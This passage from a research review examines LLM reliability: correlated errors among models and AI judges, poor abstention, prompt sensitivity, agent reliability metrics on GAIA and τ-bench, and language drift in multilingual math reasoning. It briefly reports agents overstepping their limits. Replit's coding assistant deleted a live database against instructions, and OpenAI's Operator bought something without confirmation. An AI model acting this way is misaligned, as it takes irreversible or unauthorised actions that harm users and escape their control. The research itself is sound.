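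Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share a mistake. Such errors would make up a larger share of the best models' apparent mistakes, because these models make few real ones.

Outsiders can't always tell whether two proprietary models have a common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

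In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activations of 14 open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems, and later added two models with about 70 billion. Their similarity measure is high when problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another, even if the two models' activations differ. It averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The difference also appeared in the two larger models. In mathematics, however, similarity was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

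Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly across the text of a hard problem, which makes their processing more alike. But similar activations don't mean similar mistakes, since pairs of models that gave different answers had a similarity score of 0.951, higher than the 0.906 for pairs that gave the same answer. Untrained models with random parameters were also more alike than trained ones, which means that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. The study can't show whether proprietary models follow the pattern, because outsiders can't read their activations.

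### Using one model to check another

Using one model to check another catches fewer errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a second model approves every answer that matches its own. If the second model also gets 10% of questions wrong, but its errors are independent of the first model's and spread evenly across the wrong options, it will approve about 0.3 of the 10 wrong answers on average. If it instead gets half of those 10 questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the first model in 60% of those cases, it will approve three on average.

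Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's own developer, because wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the grading model's errors. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because some of their correct answers were marked wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among newer models that judged which of two responses was better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

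*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are thus worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
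| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six proprietary and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using judges from three developers instead of one didn't make their errors more independent. The majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was only about a percentage point more accurate than the three models were on average. Errors of proprietary and open-weight judges were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, but this doesn't show that openness makes errors independent, because the open-weight judges were also small models from 2024 and much less accurate. Adding them to the six proprietary judges doubled the independent evidence, yet the mixed group's vote was still less accurate than the trio's. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed group was more accurate than the trio, 71% to 68%.

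*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Besides the shared errors, the weaker models' votes probably lowered the majority's accuracy.

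Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models can easily guess the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, but they are unlikely to invent the same title for a reference. In the citation audit, 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real. But models are also more likely to agree on famous works, so keeping only works that at least three models cite would discard many real but obscure ones.

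A second review can find something new even when the same model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. But adding reviews or using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated grader. A checker with outside evidence is safer because that evidence doesn't depend on what either model has learned.

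### Openness, size or post-training?

The clearest evidence about causes comes from comparisons that hold openness and size fixed. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI started from the same base model but got clearly different abstention recall, and Wei and colleagues made a model decline far more often just by changing its reward for saying "I don't know". For abstention, developers' post-training choices therefore explain more than openness or size.

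The case is weaker for prompt sensitivity. Llama 3.3 70B followed its instructions across ten versions of a request more often than Llama 3.1 70B did. *ProfBench* (2025), which tested models as graders of professional work, found a similar contrast in general performance. Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B, while the 405-billion-parameter version of 3.1 scored only 0.9 points higher. But size clearly matters for small models, as the smallest InternVL model shows. There is too little evidence to rank the causes of errors on easy questions.

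Post-training may not explain shared errors either. After Hossain and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on human preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and the models were small, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from the much longer training that leading models receive.

In one study, *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), which examined how agents intervene in public forums, proprietary and open-weight models did respond differently to a change in conditions, with no overlap between the groups. The researchers suggest that proprietary models learn in post-training to back off when a user objects, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the difference comes from a training choice that open-weight developers could also make.

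Whether a model is open-weight affects what users can do about its failures. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users can retrain an open-weight model however they like, while users of a proprietary model depend on the tools its developer offers. An open-weight model may therefore be the better choice for a hospital or company with the skill to train it, even if it starts out no more reliable than a proprietary one.

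The last table compares proprietary and open-weight models on each failure. The spreads come from the Spelling Bee puzzles, the citation audit, and MMStar without the careless-student prompt. For the puzzles, a higher correlation means a closer match with human difficulty.

| Failure | Direction of the difference | Spread among proprietary models | Spread among open-weight models | Strength of the evidence |
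|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | Proprietary models match human difficulty slightly better | Correlation of 0.41 to 0.42 | Correlation of 0.28 to 0.30 | Weak: two proprietary models, one open-weight family and unequal ability |
| Poor abstention | Mixed: proprietary models lead on agent tasks, with no clear gap in fabricated citations | 11 to 57% fabricated | 29 to 49% fabricated | Moderate that openness is a poor guide, weak on direction |
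| Prompt sensitivity | Proprietary models vary more on image questions, partly because they follow instructions more closely | 12.6 to 17.7 points | 8.5 to 22.6 points in five models | Weak: two proprietary models from 2024 and slightly different prompts |

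## Do the failures appear in agents, other languages and images?

Most research on errors, abstention and prompt wording uses short English questions that a model answers in a single response. But companies increasingly run the same models as agents, which work toward a goal over many steps with tools such as web browsers, databases and code. People also write to models in other languages and send them images. The findings may not apply to these uses.

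### What changes over many steps

An agent can fail most of its long tasks even if it rarely makes a mistake, because errors build up over many steps. Suppose that errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one. On a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of its tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36%. If the second agent could notice and repair half of its mistakes, it would complete 60%.

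*Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes the same decline with a formula from engineering, *R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is task length and λ is the failure rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 43% of eight-hour ones if its failure rate stayed constant.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks. A chain of such agents may therefore succeed more often than the product of their individual success rates, which assumes independent failures. But an agent that fails on the same tasks as another is also a poor check on its work.

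An agent that isn't sure can decline by stopping, asking the user or handing the task to a person. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behavior when the alternative is to invent a conclusion. The agent has to decline early enough, because one that stops halfway through a batch of refunds has already paid some of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention two cases where an agent should have asked first. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

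Tests of agents mostly give no credit for stopping. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, and sorted 56 failures by cause. The agent calculated the wrong figure in 18 cases, ran out of time in 17, usually after repeated failed repairs, and gave up without an answer in seven. All of these outcomes score zero, although a user is more likely to notice a missing answer than a wrong one. This scoring encourages agents to guess, as ordinary question sets do.

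### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed of these studies. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026: six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. GPT-5.2 counts twice because they tested it with and without reasoning. All the models are proprietary, so the study can't show how open-weight agents compare.

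The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with the agent talking to a customer and changing bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. Dropping those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since errors in an answer key make a model look overconfident.

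Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling turned off where the service allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the logs for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

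The table compares the least and most accurate agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks. The least accurate agent succeeded on 17% of its tasks and the most accurate on 80%. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For calibration and the Brier score, the tracker subtracts the usual error from 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range of all 15 |
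|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Runs use a similar mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take the actions in a similar order | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs need similar time and money | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.81 |
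| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination (AUROC) | Confidence is higher on successes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
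| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to each outcome | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Broken rules do little damage | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. It excludes safety because a good average can hide rare but disastrous failures.

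The agents also failed at things people find easy. GAIA's questions are conceptually simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right. Every model was less accurate on GAIA's hardest level than on its easiest. The levels mostly reflect how many steps a question takes, so length probably explains some of the failures.

### Does an agent get the same result twice?

Outcome consistency depends on *p*, the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task:

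consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. A task solved half the time scores 0, and one solved 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

With five runs, only a few scores are possible. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five runs also make an unstable agent's score too high on average. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it will sometimes come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance, and its average score is 0.20. An earlier version of the formula made the opposite error, giving 0 to every task with mixed results. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, so outcome scores from the first preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

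The highest corrected score, 0.87, means that between 14 and 20% of the tasks had mixed results over five runs, and the lowest, 0.55, means that 47 to 70% did. Rabanser and colleagues call consistency low for all the models. That seems fair for an airline's refund desk, where two customers with the same case should get the same decision.

An agent can score high on consistency by reliably failing. The least accurate agent, which fails five tasks in six, is more consistent than ten of the other 14 for this reason. Users also can't infer much about time or cost from an agent's consistency. Judging by the resource scores, the time and money spent on a task typically vary by 20 to 40% of the average from run to run.

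Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Nadgir and colleagues, however, found that the most accurate of five OpenAI coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, was also the most consistent, though they warn that the sample is small.

### A weakness of the robustness score

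The three robustness metrics all use the same ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1).

Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 60 out of 100, then solves tasks 41 to 100 after rewording. The score is a perfect 1 because accuracy is 60% both times, even though the outcome changed on 80 tasks. The best-to-worst spread between prompts also hides such changes. Comparing the results task by task would reveal them. Some outcomes would change even without rewording, but the five runs of the original prompt would show how many.

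The published scores may therefore understate how much wording affects agents. Even so, the models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled broken tools and altered formats, which most agents coped with well. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy after rewording, but on GAIA several dropped markedly. The researchers' explanation is that a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent on the open web can misread a question slightly and start a completely different search.

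GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors, but at least one also made its task easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Other rewordings could have lost a detail and made a task harder. Accuracy on GAIA did drop, but some of the drops may come from changes in the task rather than in its wording.

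### Agents' confidence in their own work

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination improved much less. The most accurate agent in the table has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence barely separates the tasks it solved from those it failed.

On τ-bench, every agent was badly overconfident, although newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Using the agents only for cases where their confidence was high would have gained almost nothing, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it would have gained a little. On GAIA, confidence was modestly useful for most models, but it was no more useful for the newest models than for older ones, and for some it was less useful. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

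Nadgir and colleagues found much greater underconfidence. Their five coding agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1%. Agents stated lower confidence when they had met more tool errors, but the number of tool errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded. No agent did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Each agent attempted 39 tasks five times each and failed only about 14 runs, so the study could have missed a weak ability to tell them apart.

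These agents were far too confident when changing airline bookings and far too doubtful when rerunning scientific code, so a user could not apply the same correction to both.

### Did reliability rise less than accuracy?

The study's main claim is that over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues see a plateau across the industry, because the three developers' leading models have similar overall scores.

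The two scales are hard to compare because they have different room to grow. Most robustness scores were near 1 from the start, and robustness makes up a third of the overall score, so even a large improvement in the other components raises the total only modestly. In the tracker, reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 17% to 80%, but the two are closely correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 across the 15 agents.

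Some of the rise in reliability comes from higher accuracy. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the most and least reliable agents, and it is calculated from the Brier score, which improves whenever an overconfident agent gets more tasks right. If an agent always stated 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 17% to 80% would raise its predictability score from 0.33 to 0.83, even though its confidence would still be the same for tasks it got right and tasks it got wrong.

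The individual metrics are therefore better evidence than the total. Calibration and compliance clearly improved, but discrimination hardly did, and even the best agents still give mixed results on about a sixth of their tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, similarly argues that rising benchmark scores alone don't show that compounding errors are gone, and that these errors don't mean progress has stopped.

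The figures may not hold with other scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed back the results, because the researchers used only one per benchmark. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51% with another, so a reliability score describes the model and scaffold together. Leaks also make the earlier GAIA results less reliable, because agents could reach the correct answers in a task file or find copies of the benchmark online. The original team closed these routes before publishing its final results, and added models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. It hasn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

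### Harder questions in other languages

Evidence from other languages is more scattered. On Brazilian university entrance exams, low stated uncertainty was a good sign that an answer was right. GPT-4o's confident phrasing misled people in several languages. Neither result shows whether models make stranger errors outside English.

*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports one such error. Shafique and Marchisio gave eight open-weight models, five of them reasoning models, mathematics problems in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. The problems ranged over four levels of difficulty, from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad questions. The prompt told each model to think and answer in the language of the question, and a program checked which language the model used.

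As the problems got harder, several reasoning models stopped using the requested language, often abruptly. The next table shows this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B between the easiest level and the one above it.

| Language | Correct, easiest level | Correct, next level | Reasoning in the requested language, easiest level | Reasoning in the requested language, next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
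| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The model did better on the harder problems, which is a severe case of difficulty mismatch. A Swahili speaker who saw it fail almost all of the school problems would have no reason to try it on harder ones, where it gets a third right. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems once it switches to a language it handles better. This fits the figures, since accuracy rose exactly where the model stopped using the requested language. A direct test would be to make the model reason in English on the easy Swahili problems and see whether its accuracy also rises.

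The share of written answers in the requested language also fell, from 98.1% to 0.5% in Bengali. An accuracy score still counts a reply in the wrong language as correct if its final number is right, but a student who needs the explanation in Bengali can't use it.

Reasoning training seems to contribute to language drift but not to make it inevitable. On the hardest problems, Phi-4-mini-reasoning gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language for six of the eight languages, compared with one for Phi-4-mini-instruct, its non-reasoning counterpart. The largest reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, kept its answers in the requested language for all eight. It never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, but this doesn't affect a user who reads only the answer.

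Two of the models that drifted still gave many answers in the wrong language on the hardest problems, even when they were allowed to reason in any language. Storing the parameters with fewer bits reduced the drift in some models and increased it in others, so two services hosting the same open-weight model could differ in how often they reply in the wrong language.

All eight models are small or mid-sized, and the questions cover only mathematics. The study also included no questions that a model should decline, and it didn't test several wordings of the same question.

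### Questions about images

Models that read images miscount objects, and their accuracy on image questions changes with the prompt. The evidence on abstention and confidence with images is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues report agents' confidence on GAIA questions, some of which include an image, but they break the results down by difficulty and don't separate out the questions with images.

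Results from text may not carry over to images, because an image adds a second source of uncertainty. A model asked about the dose on a photographed medicine label may lack information about the drug, or it may be unable to read the label. It should look up the drug in the first case and request a sharper photo in the second. *AbstentionBench* made text questions unanswerable by deleting facts. Researchers could do the same with images by blurring or cropping out the part that matters, so that a model that still gave a dose would be guessing.

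The last table shows where each failure has turned up. "No result" marks a gap in these studies, which other researchers may have filled.

| Failure | Agents | Other languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | Found on GAIA, whose questions people mostly get right | Found in a small reasoning model in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | Found in counting objects |
| Poor abstention | Models differ in how well they hold back, and most tests don't reward it | No result | No result |
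| Confidence that doesn't reveal errors | Found in coding and airline tasks, less so on GAIA | Mixed: useful on Brazilian exams, misleading in GPT-4o's phrasing | No result |
| Prompt sensitivity | Found on GAIA, but little on τ-bench in most leading models | No result | Found, though some prompts changed the task as well as the wording |
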